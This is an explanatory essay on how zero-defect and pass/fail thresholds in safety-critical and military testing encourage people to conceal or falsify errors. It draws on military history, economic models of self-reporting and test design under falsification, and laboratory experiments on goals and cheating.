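# How zero-defect pass/fail thresholds affect the reporting of errors in safety-critical testing

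## What zero-defect testing is and how it can distort error reports

A zero-defect standard is a rule or expectation under which any single error counts as failure. Organisations apply such standards mostly where mistakes can kill people, as in aviation, nuclear power and weapons handling. Critics argue that these standards can reduce the number of errors people report without reducing the number they make. The people closest to a task find most of the errors in it, and many of those errors are their own. If one recorded error can end a career or stop a product, they have a reason not to report it. The organisation's error figures then improve, but it loses the information it needs to fix the cause.

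The standard is also harsher than it sounds. Suppose a technician performs each step of a procedure correctly 99 times in 100, and a test consists of 100 independent steps. Her chance of a flawless run is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so she fails nearly two tests in three. With a pass mark of 90 percent, she would almost never fail. A zero-defect rule therefore gives even very competent people a reason to hide errors.

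### From missile factories to the officer corps

The term "zero defects" comes from manufacturing. In the early 1960s the Martin Company, an American aerospace firm, was building the Pershing missile for the US Army in Orlando, Florida. Lockheed Martin's historical account *Zero Defects* (2018) lists four principles set out by Philip Crosby, the programme's quality control manager. They were that quality means conformance to requirements, that preventing defects is better than inspecting for and correcting them, that the standard is zero defects, and that quality is measured in money, as the cost of failing to conform. Aircraft makers in the Second World War could leave minor defects to be fixed during routine maintenance, but a multi-stage rocket could not be serviced after launch.

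*Development and Control of the Pershing Quality Program*, a technical paper on the Pershing missile, reports that the programme's most important lesson was that people "will perform to the tolerance level of management". This is encouraging for workmanship, but it may also apply to reporting. Workers who learn that their managers will tolerate no defects can either make fewer defects or report fewer of those they make.

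The programme the Pentagon went on to promote was much milder than the phrase "zero defects" now suggests. In *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965), the Department of Defense insisted that participation be voluntary and stated that the programme was neither a way of evaluating employees nor "a technique for censuring error". Targets came in steps, so a plant might begin by trying to halve the defect rate of one troublesome assembly. The Department advised against public charts of individual performance and wanted workers to fill in forms naming the conditions around them that caused mistakes. One sheet-metal worker reported that his machine was too close to a wall for him to handle large sheets, which was producing defective material. The plant moved the large sheets to other machines until it could move the wall. A worker who feared that defects would count against him might have thrown away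 the spoiled metal and not reported the problem.

The Department considered whether people would hide their errors. It wrote that, in the experience of many organisations, the typical employee does not try to cover up his mistakes, but it gave no figures. The programme also had some consequences for individuals, because supervisors could use quality statistics and the usual tools of employee evaluation when recommending people for formal recognition.

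By 1970, some in the Army were using "zero defects" as a criticism. The Chief of Staff had ordered an assessment of the officer corps, and the US Army War College questioned about 450 officers for its *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970). They repeatedly described an ambitious commander, soon to move on, who was determined to submit reports showing "faultless completion of a variety of tasks". The College recommended that the Army publicly acknowledge that mistakes in training are expected and that "zero defects" does not suit every aspect of management. The officers questioned came largely from service schools, and the College conceded that the sample could not be used to describe the whole officer corps statistically.

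The complaint returned in force when the American military shrank after the Cold War. In *The Hidden Cost of Down-Sizing*, a student paper, Army lieutenant colonel Kissel (1999) blamed the cuts for a new intolerance of mistakes. He believed that the term had been absent from military language twenty years earlier, which the 1970 study contradicts. He also cited a 1996 Army assessment in which about 61 percent of active-duty officers agreed that the Army was moving toward a zero-defects mentality. That figure measures officers' opinions of the Army, not the number of hidden errors. Kissel was mostly concerned with commanders who made every decision themselves and subordinates who avoided risk. Such timidity may have the same cause as false reporting, but evidence of it does not show that errors were misreported.

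Some critics of the zero-defect mentality accept the standard in certain situations. General Charles Krulak, then Commandant of the Marine Corps, whom Kissel quotes, granted that some situations leave no room for error and call for close supervision, but he objected to leaders who could not tell which situations these were. American military leadership still uses the phrase. Olay (2025), in *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised to end a "zero-defect command culture" and to stop minor infractions from burdening people for the rest of their careers.

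### Pass marks, stakes and who writes the report

Arguments about zero defects often conflate the pass mark, what a person loses by failing, and who produces the report, though these can vary independently. In the same speech, as Olay reports, Hegseth required troops in combat-related jobs to score at least 70 percent on a fitness test. That mark leaves a lot of room for imperfection, but the stakes are high, because he told those who could not pass to look for a new position or profession. A pilot practising alone in a simulator might face the reverse, an exercise that demands a perfect run but only has to be repeated if the pilot fails.

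Some definitions concern only the consequences of an error. *Mission Command and Zero Error Tolerance Cannot Coexist*, a U.S. Naval Institute article, defines "zero error tolerance" as strict punishment for breaking a stated rule, which the person in authority cannot adjust to the circumstances. An organisation could drop that policy and still count every error.

High stakes give people a motive to distort a result, but they also need the opportunity. A candidate has little chance to hide a wrong answer on a supervised, machine-scored exam, while a commander who fills in the spreadsheet on his own unit can easily leave out a defect. A commentary in Task & Purpose, *There's a systemic lack of integrity among military leaders*, predicts that no unit leader will be the first among his peers to admit to a defect or two when the target is zero. AI developers are in a similar position when they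 test their own models against capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards.

A test's formal pass mark is the score the written rules require, while its effective pass mark is the score a person must reach in practice to avoid harm to a career or product. Suppose twenty officers take a test with a formal pass mark of 90 percent. Fourteen score 100 and six score between 92 and 98, so everyone passes. A promotion board must then choose ten of the twenty, whose files are otherwise similar, and it first rules out the six who scored below 100. For anyone who wants the promotion, the effective pass mark is therefore 100 percent.

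Kissel describes how this came about in the armed services of the 1990s. Performance ratings had risen until nearly everyone's looked excellent, so promotion boards had to distinguish officers by relatively minor characteristics. Officers concluded that they needed a "mistake free" career. Competition also increased because the number of people in uniform fell from roughly 2.4 million in 1989 to 1.42 million a decade later. *Lying to Ourselves*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, gives a similar account of mandatory training: officers need perfect scores to keep up with their peers, and one who honestly reports less than 100 percent may destroy his career. Both accounts are observers' arguments and include no measurements of how often boards actually decided this way. Investigators who examined cheating by nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana did find that officers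 were expected to score 100 percent when the pass mark was 90.

False reports can push the effective mark up further. If four of the fourteen perfect scores in the example came from cheating, an officer who honestly scored 96 is competing against those four false scores.

A pass/fail rule can allow some defects, because pass/fail means only that the result has two values, and the line between them can sit anywhere. The US Army War College proposed pass/fail inspections without numerical scores as part of an effort to reduce statistical competition within organisations. Such inspections would remove some of the incentive to hide faults. If the inspectors allow five minor faults, a commander whose unit has three gains nothing by hiding them, because the unit passes either way. A commander whose unit has six still has a strong reason to hide one. Conversely, a test scored from 0 to 100 works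 as a zero-defect test if any score below 100 puts a career at risk.

### How people distort a report, and how organisations try to prevent it

The main kinds of distortion can be illustrated with a hypothetical airline workshop where a mechanic loses his promotion if he has one recorded error. Concealment is leaving a known error out of a report. For example, the mechanic realises he left a bolt loose, tightens it the next morning and does not record the error. Falsification is recording a result known to be false, or passing a test by cheating. The mechanic would be falsifying if he entered a torque reading he never took, or copied a colleague's answers in his annual exam.

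Not looking means avoiding or weakening a test so that no reportable error is found. The workshop's manager might order a check of only five of the forty bolts that need it, and choose the five his best mechanic fitted. People can also reclassify an error as something milder. A supervisor might log the loose bolt under "routine adjustment", a category that isn't held against anyone.

Some of these are much easier for an investigator to detect than others. A false torque reading is in the logbook, where someone can compare it with the bolt. Reclassification also leaves an entry, and may show up as a sudden increase in the milder category. Concealment leaves no entry, but the mechanic knows what he did and may admit it. After a weakened test, there may be nobody who knows about the fault and could admit it, and the manager can usually defend checking five bolts as a reasonable sample.

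Organisations have several ways to reduce the incentive without giving up on standards:

- A graded result is a result reported on a scale, with consequences that rise in steps rather than all at once. The mechanic's first loose bolt might bring extra training, and only a pattern of them a suspension.
- A non-jeopardy assessment records a result for learning and carries no penalty for the person tested.
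- Protected reporting limits punishment for people who report their own errors, usually excluding crimes and deliberate violations.

None of these guarantees honest reports. A graded scale can end up with a pass mark of 100 in practice, as the promotion example showed, and people will use a protected scheme only if they trust the protection.

### Why a fall in reported errors is ambiguous

The number of errors in an organisation's records is the number people made multiplied by the share that they reported. Usually only the product is visible. Suppose a workshop logs 80 errors a year, introduces a zero-defect rule, and logs 40 the year after. Very different histories fit those two figures:

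| What happened | Errors made | Share reported | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Work improved, reporting did not change | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Work did not change, reporting halved | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Work got worse, reporting collapsed | 160 | 25% | 40 |

Lockheed Martin credits Crosby's standards with a 25 percent fall in the Pershing programme's overall rejection rate and a 30 percent fall in scrap costs. Both figures would fall if workers made fewer bad parts, but also if inspectors began to pass bad parts. There is no particular reason to suspect the Pershing inspectors, but lax inspection cannot be ruled out from these two figures alone. The Department of Defense also listed customer complaints as a source of data, alongside inspection reports and scrap costs. Customers have no stake in the factory's score, so if rejections fell while complaints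 rose, lax inspection would be the likelier explanation.

A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Department told programme administrators that a significant increase in reported defects was often the first sign that a supervisor needed help in finding a cause. That is surely true sometimes, but the increase could also mean that workers in that part of the plant have begun to trust the forms. In that case, a manager who treats it as bad news will teach them to stop reporting defects.

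To distinguish the errors that occurred from those that were reported, researchers must know the true number of errors or have a second count that the reporters do not control. The available kinds of evidence differ greatly in how well they meet this requirement. Researchers can use a formal model to work out when someone would benefit from hiding an error, but the model contains no observations of actual behaviour. In laboratory experiments, they can often compare what participants did with what they reported, though the stakes are usually small sums of money and never a career. Investigators can reconstruct a single case from documents and testimony, but they mostly see cases in which the attempt to hide an error failed. Anonymous surveys can include people who were never caught, but they rely on respondents' memory and candour.

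Counts of reports before and after a change in penalties come from workplaces where the stakes are real, but the ambiguity in the table affects them most. Accident figures can help, because a crash is hard to leave out of the record. If reports of small errors fall by half while the crash rate stays level, reduced reporting becomes the more plausible explanation. However, crashes are so rare in most organisations that a level rate over a few years may be chance.

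## What formal models predict about thresholds and concealment

Economists have built several models of people who hold information that others could use against them. These models show which rule changes would give such people a stronger incentive to be honest.

### When it pays to report an error

Suppose an airline mechanic realises he left a bolt loose. If he reports the error, he loses L, for example the extra pay that a promotion would have brought. If he says nothing, someone discovers the error with probability p, and he then loses F, which includes the original penalty and the punishment for hiding the error. His expected loss from silence is pF. A mechanic who cares only about his own losses reports the error if L is less than pF and conceals it if L is greater.

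Suppose he measures his losses in days of pay, with L = 100, p = 0.1 and F = 500. Silence costs him 50 days on average and a report costs him 100, so he conceals the error. His employer could change his mind by cutting the penalty for an honest report, by punishing concealment more harshly, or by inspecting more often:

| Rule | L | p | F | pF | What he does | Expected cost to him of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
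| One recorded error costs the promotion | 100 | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | Conceals | 50 |
| Graded penalty for an honest report | 20 | 0.1 | 500 | 50 | Reports | 20 |
| Harsher penalty for hiding errors | 100 | 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 | Reports | 100 |
| More inspections | 100 | 0.3 | 500 | 150 | Reports | 100 |

The last column gives the smaller of L and pF, which is the penalty the mechanic will choose. It measures his incentive to tighten the bolt properly in the first place. Under the first rule, the employer has announced a penalty of 100 days, but the mechanic faces an expected penalty of only 50 days because he can hide the error. A penalty of 49 days would make him almost as careful, and he would report the error. In this model, raising the penalty above pF stops him from reporting errors without making him more careful.

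With a lenient penalty of 20 days, he reports the error, but he also has less reason to avoid making it. If detection is very unlikely, he won't report it even under a mild penalty. With L = 20 and F = 500, he reports only if p is above 4 percent.

Raising F gives the mechanic more reason both to report his errors and to avoid them, but F has a limit. An employer can dismiss someone only once, so where a single honest report already ends a career, the penalty for hiding the error can hardly be much harsher. If L and F are equal, the mechanic conceals the error unless detection is certain. Criminal penalties can raise F above L again, but they may also fall on honest people, because an inspector can't easily tell a mechanic who never noticed the loose bolt from one who noticed and kept quiet.

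The inequality leaves out honesty, loyalty, and the mechanic's fear that the bolt will kill someone. To add honesty, let H be the number of days' pay he would give up to avoid deceiving his employer, so that he reports if L is less than pF + H. Under the first rule in the table, an H of just over 50 is enough. If mechanics' values of H were spread evenly between 0 and 200, three quarters of them would report at L = 100 and only a quarter at L = 200. A harsher rule would then reduce reporting gradually, and some people would still report despite heavy losses to themselves. Loyalty can discourage reporting, since a report may also keep a colleague from being promoted. Laboratory experiments, unlike the model, can measure how much weight people give to honesty.

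### The best penalty for an honest report

A standard result in the economics of law enforcement is that the penalty for a report should be about pF. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derived it for polluters, firms that break safety rules and people who commit crimes. In their basic model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act, and some benefit from it more than others. An authority examines a random share of the population. Each examination has a cost and always reveals whether the person committed the act. Offenders it catches pay a fine up to some maximum, perhaps everything they own. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller, certain fine and is not examined.

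The best fine for people who confess equals the expected fine for silence. The model assumes that people who are indifferent between confessing and staying silent will confess; in practice the fine for confessing would have to be slightly lower. The same people offend as before, because offending costs them the same on average, but now they all confess, so the authority no longer has to examine them. In a workshop of 1,000 mechanics, 200 of whom have made an error, inspectors who check 10 percent of everyone must examine 100 people. If the 200 confess, the inspectors need to check only 10 percent of the other 800, or 80 people, to keep the same deterrent.

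Most of these examples are deliberate acts rather than accidents like a loose bolt, but Kaplow and Shavell argue that this makes little difference. Their results also hold when an act causes harm only some of the time and people report the harm, as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical spill and reports any spill that happens anyway. A more serious gap for safety is that they mainly count savings on examinations and punishments, plus the relief of risk-averse people who prefer a certain fine to a gamble. They mention only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. In aviation, most of the value of an error report lies in preventing the next accident, so losing reports does more harm than it does in their model.

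They also consider offences of different severity. The best penalties for an honest report then rise with the harm done, up to a maximum, which amounts to a graded result. The best examination rates fall as the reported act gets worse, from the highest rate for people who report nothing to zero for those who confess to the worst acts. An organisation that inspects the units that admit faults and leaves units with spotless records alone does the reverse, and so adds the inspection to L.

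Kaplow and Shavell suggest that many people still hide what they did because the discount for confessing may be too small, because they underestimate the risk or do not know they broke a rule, or because they know their own chance of detection is low. The last group is hard to persuade. If p averages 0.1 across the workshop but is 0.02 for a mechanic who works alone at night, his expected penalty for staying silent is only 10 days, so he will not confess if the penalty for confessing is 49 days. Cutting that penalty below 10 days for everyone would get him to report but would weaken the deterrent for all the others. Kaplow and Shavell had the impression that discounts in practice were often too small, but they offered no data.

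In some settings the advantage of self-reporting disappears. Processing a report costs money, and the authority must process every report but only a fraction of unreported offences. With p = 0.1, under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, self-reporting is better only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. A workshop that logged every dropped screw might well fall short of that ratio. Self-reporting also saves little when the authority must keep watch anyway. Police, for example, would have to stay at the roadside even if some drivers confessed to speeding. Both exceptions assume that nobody learns anything useful from the report.

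The case for self-reporting in their model is stronger when examinations can be wrong, because deterring people then takes more examinations and confessions make more of them unnecessary. But if every guilty person confesses, everyone the authority punishes for a false report is innocent. This is a good reason to be wary of raising F to 1,500 when inspectors cannot reliably tell ignorance from concealment.

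### How rare a perfect record should be

If clean records deserve the most scrutiny, it helps to know how often honest work would produce them. The technician with 100 steps to perform had a 37 percent chance of one flawless run, and the chance of a perfect record falls further with repeated tests. If an officer takes a test every month for three years and has a 5 percent chance of making an error on each, her chance of 36 perfect results is 0.95^36, or about 16 percent.

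In a force of 200 such officers, about 32 should have a perfect record, and luck would rarely push the number above 45. If 180 had perfect records, either the 5 percent estimate would have to be badly wrong or something other than luck would have to explain the difference. For 90 percent of the force to earn perfect records honestly, each officer's chance of a slip would have to be about 0.3 percent per test. If each test had 100 questions, that would be one wrong answer in roughly 34,000.

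Cheating is one explanation, but there are several innocent ones:

- The test may be very easy, or may draw on a small set of questions that everyone has memorised.
- Officers may be allowed to retake a test until they pass, with only the last score on file.
- Those who slip may leave the force, so that the people still serving after three years are the ones who never did.
- Slips may be concentrated in a few people. If 80 percent of officers never slip and the other 20 percent slip on a quarter of their tests, the average is still 5 percent, but 80 percent of the force has a perfect record.

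An investigator can separate some of these by giving the usual questions under outside supervision, with no penalty for errors. Officers who honestly memorised the answers will still do well, but those who relied on copying will not. Both groups would do badly on new questions, so new questions would not distinguish them.

A suspicious total is also weak evidence about any individual. Suppose 20 of the 200 officers cheat and always get perfect scores, while the other 180 are honest and make an error 5 percent of the time. About 28 honest officers will have perfect records, so cheats will hold 20 of the roughly 48 perfect records, or 41 percent. Most perfect records are still genuine, but a promotion board that considers only officers with perfect records raises the share of cheats among its candidates from 10 to 41 percent.

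### Pass marks when people can fake the score

A test might work better if its design anticipates cheating. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez‐Richet and Skreta (2022) modelled an examiner who knows that candidates can secretly fake their results. They were motivated partly by the case of car makers whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. In the model, every candidate wants to pass, and the drawbacks of faking grow as the faked result moves further from the true one. These drawbacks can include expected fines, reputational damage, technical expense and dislike of lying. The examiner wants to pass only those who truly meet the standard, and announces the test beforehand.

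Suppose the true standard is a score of 80 and candidates' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each candidate gains 10 from passing and loses 1 for every point he fakes, so he will fake at most 10 points. With a pass mark of 80, everyone with a true score between 70 and 80 fakes the difference and passes. The examiner can fix this by raising the pass mark to 90. A candidate who truly scores 80 is just willing to fake the 10 points he needs, but one who truly scores 79 would need to fake 11, so he gives up. The candidates who pass are then exactly those who meet the true standard.

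But candidates between 80 and 90 now pass only by cheating, and the examiner relies on this. Perez‐Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they prove that the best tests in their model require it. So when the effective pass mark is well above the true standard, many of those who cheat may be competent enough to meet the true standard honestly.

That is less reassuring than it may sound, because the examiner in the model wants only a correct pass/fail decision. An organisation that tests its staff usually also wants to know which questions they get wrong, so that it can train them. Faked answers hide which questions those are, even when every candidate deserves to pass.

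When faking is cheap, a higher pass mark is no longer enough. The best designs for the same candidates are as follows:

| Cost of faking one point | Best test | Who passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass mark of 90 | Everyone at 80 or above, nobody below |
| 0.4 | Certain pass only for a recorded 100, with random passes for some lower scores | Everyone at 80 or above; 16 percent of those at 79, falling to none at 75 |
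| 0.2 | Same, but with some random failures even at 100 | 80 percent of those at 80 or above; 38 percent of those at 79, falling to none at 60 |
| 0 | No test works | Nobody, because the scores mean nothing |

The random passes are meant to remove the incentive to cheat. A candidate with a true score of 79 already has a 16 percent chance of passing honestly, so he can gain only 8.4 by faking. Each faked point takes 0.4 off his payoff, so faking 21 points would exactly cancel that gain. Regulators could hardly license unfit mechanics at random, so the practical lesson is probably to make faking harder, for instance by having outsiders supervise the exam.

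The result depends on the cost of faking relative to the value of passing, so the stakes matter too. Multiplying the value of a pass by five has the same effect as cutting the cost of faking to a fifth, which moves the example from the first row of the table to the third. An organisation that raises the stakes without changing supervision should therefore expect its test to become less informative.

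Perez‐Richet and Skreta also consider the case where the examiner can see how much faking has taken place. In that case, having more than two grades helps. With three, the examiner can design the middle grade so that just enough of the candidates who receive it deserve to pass. Any extra faking lowers the average quality in that grade, so the examiner stops passing candidates who receive it, and the faker loses passes he would otherwise have had.

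In a simplified version of the model with only good and bad candidates, the best test with many grades gives the examiner at least half the benefit of perfect information, even if faking takes no effort. A three-grade test gives at least 80 percent of the best test's benefit, while a two-grade test can give none. These figures assume perfect detection, and the mechanism fits a car maker submitting a whole fleet better than it fits one officer sitting one exam.

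However, grades don't help much if too much depends on them. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) modelled a decision that depends on a score. People in the model differ in their ability to inflate their scores, and they inflate them more when the score carries more weight. Suppose an officer with a true score of 80 can add up to 20 points by gaming the test, while a colleague with a true score of 90 cannot game it. At a weight of 1, the officer reports 100 and beats the colleague's 90. At a weight of 0.4, he adds only 8 points and reports 88, so the board ranks them correctly.

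The decision-maker should therefore give the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a weight of 1 would be right if nobody gamed the score. A decision-maker who kept adjusting to the gaming would settle at 0.7, but the best choice might be 0.6. At that weight people game the score less, so it becomes more reliable and a weight of 0.75 looks right. The decision-maker has to stay at 0.6 anyway, because people would game the score more if its weight rose. A promotion board may find that difficult when it is reviewing excellent scores.

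If everyone inflates their score by the same amount, this problem disappears, because the board can subtract the inflation and the ranking stays correct. The model also covers only rules in which the outcome rises linearly with the score, so it applies to a pass/fail rule by analogy at most.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In the models so far, everyone either knows about an error or has to take the test. Someone who can choose whether to look for errors can also respond to a harsher penalty by not looking. Suppose the mechanic can recheck yesterday's bolts, with a 30 percent chance of finding a mistake of his own, and values the peace of mind from rechecking at 20 days' pay. Under the original rule, he would conceal a mistake at an average cost of 50 days' pay, so rechecking has an expected cost of 15. He therefore rechecks but conceals any mistake he finds. If the employer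 raises F to 1,500, he would report a mistake at a cost of 100 days' pay. Rechecking then has an expected cost of 30, so he doesn't do it. With the graded penalty of 20 days' pay, the expected cost is only 6, so he rechecks and reports any mistake he finds.

This example assumes nobody will blame him for a fault he did not know about. If he expects to lose 100 days whenever a bolt fails in flight, whether or not he knew about the fault, he gains more from checking.

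Polinsky and Shavell found much the same problem for companies in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). In their model, each firm sells a product of unknown danger and can pay to find out how dangerous it is. Customers buy less if they expect more harm. The law either requires the firm to publish what it finds or lets it keep quiet. In the first version of the model, the firm pays no compensation for injuries.

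Suppose a firm earns 16 if customers know its product is safe, 4 if they know it is dangerous, and 9 if nobody knows which, with equal chances of each. If the firm must disclose its test results, testing earns it 16 or 4, an average of 10, which is 1 more than it earns without testing. If it may stay silent, customers will suspect silent firms of hiding something, so silence might earn 7, whether or not the firm has tested. Testing then earns it 16 or 7, an average of 11.5, which is 4.5 more than it earns without testing. A firm whose test costs 3 will therefore run it only if it can hide a bad result.

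Voluntary disclosure thus raises the value of testing in two ways. A firm that gets bad results can withhold them, and not testing becomes less profitable because customers distrust silence. That distrust never becomes strong enough to force every firm that tests to disclose its results, because customers cannot tell firms that are hiding bad results from firms that never tested.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. Under voluntary disclosure, the public sees more favorable results, because more firms test and those with good results publish them, but unfavorable results stay hidden. For someone deciding whether to board an aircraft, the unfavorable results surely matter most. However, firms in the model cannot repair a product after testing it, because they choose their level of care before they learn the risk. If real firms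 fix the faults they find without disclosing them, secret testing improves safety more than the model predicts.

A duty to disclose test results would have no drawback if regulators could control exactly which tests firms run, because firms could not skip a test to avoid learning its result. Regulators have only partial control, so a firm can meet every requirement and still avoid the test most likely to go badly. Polinsky and Shavell note, for example, that American rules required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test how a mattress burns but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

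The disclosure rule also stops mattering under strict liability, where firms must compensate everyone their products injure, however careful they were. Customers then no longer need to know the danger, because they expect full payment for any harm, and the firm has its own reasons to find out, because it pays for that harm. If customers can protect themselves, say by taking a drug with food, and lose their compensation when they fail to, the firm even gains from publishing bad news. Liability only for carelessness does not have this effect in the model, since firms take just enough care to avoid paying. Full compensation has limits in aviation or nuclear work, where the victims may be dead and the damage may exceed what the company owns.

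### The case for strict thresholds

These models also give some support to strict rules, because a severe penalty for errors works well when detection is nearly certain. If p is 0.9 and F is 500, the mechanic reports at any penalty below 450 days, and each increase up to that point makes him more careful. Detection is close to certain in a machine-scored exam in a supervised room, or in a cockpit where a recorder logs every control movement. The objection to zero-defect rules is strongest when only the person who made the error knows about it.

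Perez‐Richet and Skreta's results also favour a pass mark above the true standard when faking is possible but expensive. This supports being strict, but not necessarily demanding perfection. In the example with a true standard of 80, a pass mark of 90 was enough, and a mark of 100 would have failed everyone with a true score below 90. Reporting results in less detail can also help. Frankel and Kartik cite earlier research in which merging test outcomes made people more willing to take a test voluntarily. For example, a candidate who fears scoring 91 may accept a test that reports only a pass.

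The other arguments for strictness are practical. With a simple rule, people know in advance what L is. If a graded scheme leaves the penalty to a supervisor's judgement, a nervous mechanic may assume the worst and hide an error that would have carried a 20-day penalty. A published scale with fixed steps mostly avoids this.

A zero-defect limit may also be harder to bargain over. If a workshop is allowed five minor faults, its manager can argue that the sixth was part of the fifth, and an inspector who gives way once will hear the same argument next year. A limit of zero prevents arguments about how many faults are too many, but people can still argue about what counts as a fault, and they have more reason to. Recording one loose bolt as "routine adjustment" saves the mechanic 100 days under the zero-defect rule and 20 under the graded one.

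In Kaplow and Shavell's model, greater harm justifies a heavier penalty only when examinations also become more frequent. This qualifies the common defense of zero-defect rules that some errors are too dangerous to tolerate. An employer who raises L from 100 to 200 without changing p or F gets no additional care from a self-interested mechanic, who was already hiding his errors at 100.

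## Laboratory experiments on targets and false reporting

Formal models predict when a self-interested person would hide an error, but not how many people are that self-interested. Laboratory experiments can help because researchers can let people score their own work while secretly recording the true score.

### Claiming to have reached a target

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) describes an experiment in which 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. They did this for seven rounds, with new letters each time. One group was told to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round but received no payment for reaching it. A third had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it. The researchers made the goal hard by setting it at the 90th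 percentile of performance in a pilot study.

Afterwards, the participants checked their own words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made at least nine valid words. The experimenters left the room. Participants put their unsigned workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, and those in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. Lying seemed impossible to detect, but each participant had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, so the researchers could match every workbook to its answer sheet without knowing whose they were.

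| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Made at least one false claim of nine words | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with nine valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which participants claimed nine words | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| False claims after making exactly eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

The paid group claimed to have reached the target in a third of rounds but actually reached it in about a quarter.

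The gap between the paid group and the group without a goal is 20 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 34, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence that a goal without money leads people to lie is weaker. The difference in the share of people who lied is significant only in the one-sided test that Schweitzer and colleagues used (p = 0.048), and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. They also found no significant difference between the two groups with goals, so the experiment doesn't show that money increased lying.

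Some false claims of success could be careless mistakes, but careless people should also fail to claim some rounds in which they had succeeded. In both groups with goals, false claims of success were significantly more common than false reports of failure. In the group without a goal, the two were about equally common.

People made false claims most often when they had just missed the goal. In the paid group, they did so in nearly half of the rounds in which they had eight valid words. Honest miscounting may explain part of this, since someone who lists nine words may not notice that one is invalid. However, the group without a goal made the same false claim in only 15 percent of such rounds. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself and a near miss is more painful to admit. The first reason fits the assumption in Perez-Richet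 and Skreta's model that a result is harder to fake the further it is from the truth.

This finding matters for zero-defect tests because they produce many narrow failures. When the technician with 100 steps fails such a test, there is a 58 percent chance that she made exactly one error. If people are most tempted to lie when they are one step short, a zero-defect rule repeatedly puts competent people in that position.

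Most participants were nevertheless honest. In the paid group, 70 percent never made a false claim, even though claiming success in every round would have earned them the most money with almost no chance of detection. Only one person took money outright, keeping a dollar for a round that he or she had not claimed as a success.

### All-or-nothing pay compared with pay per word

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010), in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat*, used the same word game to compare paying people for reaching a target with other ways of paying them. The 158 Canadian undergraduates marked one another's words, then got their own workbooks back and could correct any mistakes in the marking. Participants who raised their own score by overruling a correct marking were therefore probably doing so on purpose.

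| | Pay per word | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0.40 per word | $3.60 per round with nine or more words | $3.60 per round at or above the session's 85th percentile |
| Participants | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Overruled a correct marking to raise their score | 25% | 46% | 26% |
| Extra words claimed this way, per person | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Under the target scheme, someone with eight words could gain $3.60 by falsely claiming a ninth, compared with only $0.40 when paid by the word. Both schemes paid $3.60 in total for exactly nine words, so the target group wasn't lying for a larger total payment. This is fairly close to a test of graded against pass/fail results, and the graded scheme led to less false reporting. Within the target group, people were also more likely to lie the closer they were to nine words.

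The result weakens somewhat under a stricter definition of cheating. About a quarter of the false words in the target group earned no money, for example because the participant already had nine. Without these, 41 percent of the target group cheated, compared with 25 percent of those paid by the word. This difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The target group still lied for profit in clearly more rounds, 17 percent against 6 percent. A more basic problem is that Cadsby and colleagues ran each pay scheme in a single session, so anything unusual about one session, such as a group of friends who cheated together, would look like an effect of the scheme.

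The tournament was also all-or-nothing, but people cheated no more in it than when they were paid by the word. Cadsby and colleagues suggest this was because contestants didn't know how many words they would need to win, and because a lie would take a bonus from a fellow student rather than from the experimenters. Officers competing for promotion may feel the same reluctance to cheat each other. But when the board favours perfect scores, every officer knows which score he needs and how many errors he would have to hide to get it.

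In the group paid per word, one participant claimed 38 extra words, almost half of the words falsely claimed in that group. An employer can look for such exaggerated claims, but someone lying under a target scheme needs to claim only enough to reach the target. Cadsby and colleagues therefore suggest random checks of people who report reaching it. In a zero-defect test, this would mean checking people with clean records, which Kaplow and Shavell's model also supports.

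### Later experiments

Some later experiments found similar effects, and others did not. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes an experiment in which 159 undergraduates performed a series of tasks for money, and high goals led more of them to cheat. This result supports the 2004 study but is not fully independent of it, because Ordóñez was an author of both.

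Two experiments in Nishioka's *Goal-setting and Unethical Behavior* (2018) did not reproduce the near-miss finding. Participants managed a simulated toy factory with a target of 100 boxes. Their decisions had no effect on the result. They saw a graph that ended at either 95.5 or 75 boxes, then reported their output from memory. In the first experiment, with 121 students, those who had just missed the target overstated their output by about 3 boxes on average and the others by less than 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, 281 students had a chance to win $50 if they reached the target, and both groups overstated their output by about 1.7 boxes.

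These results are weaker evidence against the original finding than they seem. Nishioka measured the average size of the overstatement, while Schweitzer and colleagues measured how often people falsely claimed success. To reach the target of 100 boxes, someone at 95.5 needs to add only 4.5, but someone at 75 needs to add 25. If everyone at 95.5 falsely reported 100, and only 18 percent of those at 75 did, both groups would overstate by the same average of 4.5 boxes. Participants may also have suspected that the computer had stored the true figure. The experiments had no group without a target, so they cannot show whether targets cause lying.

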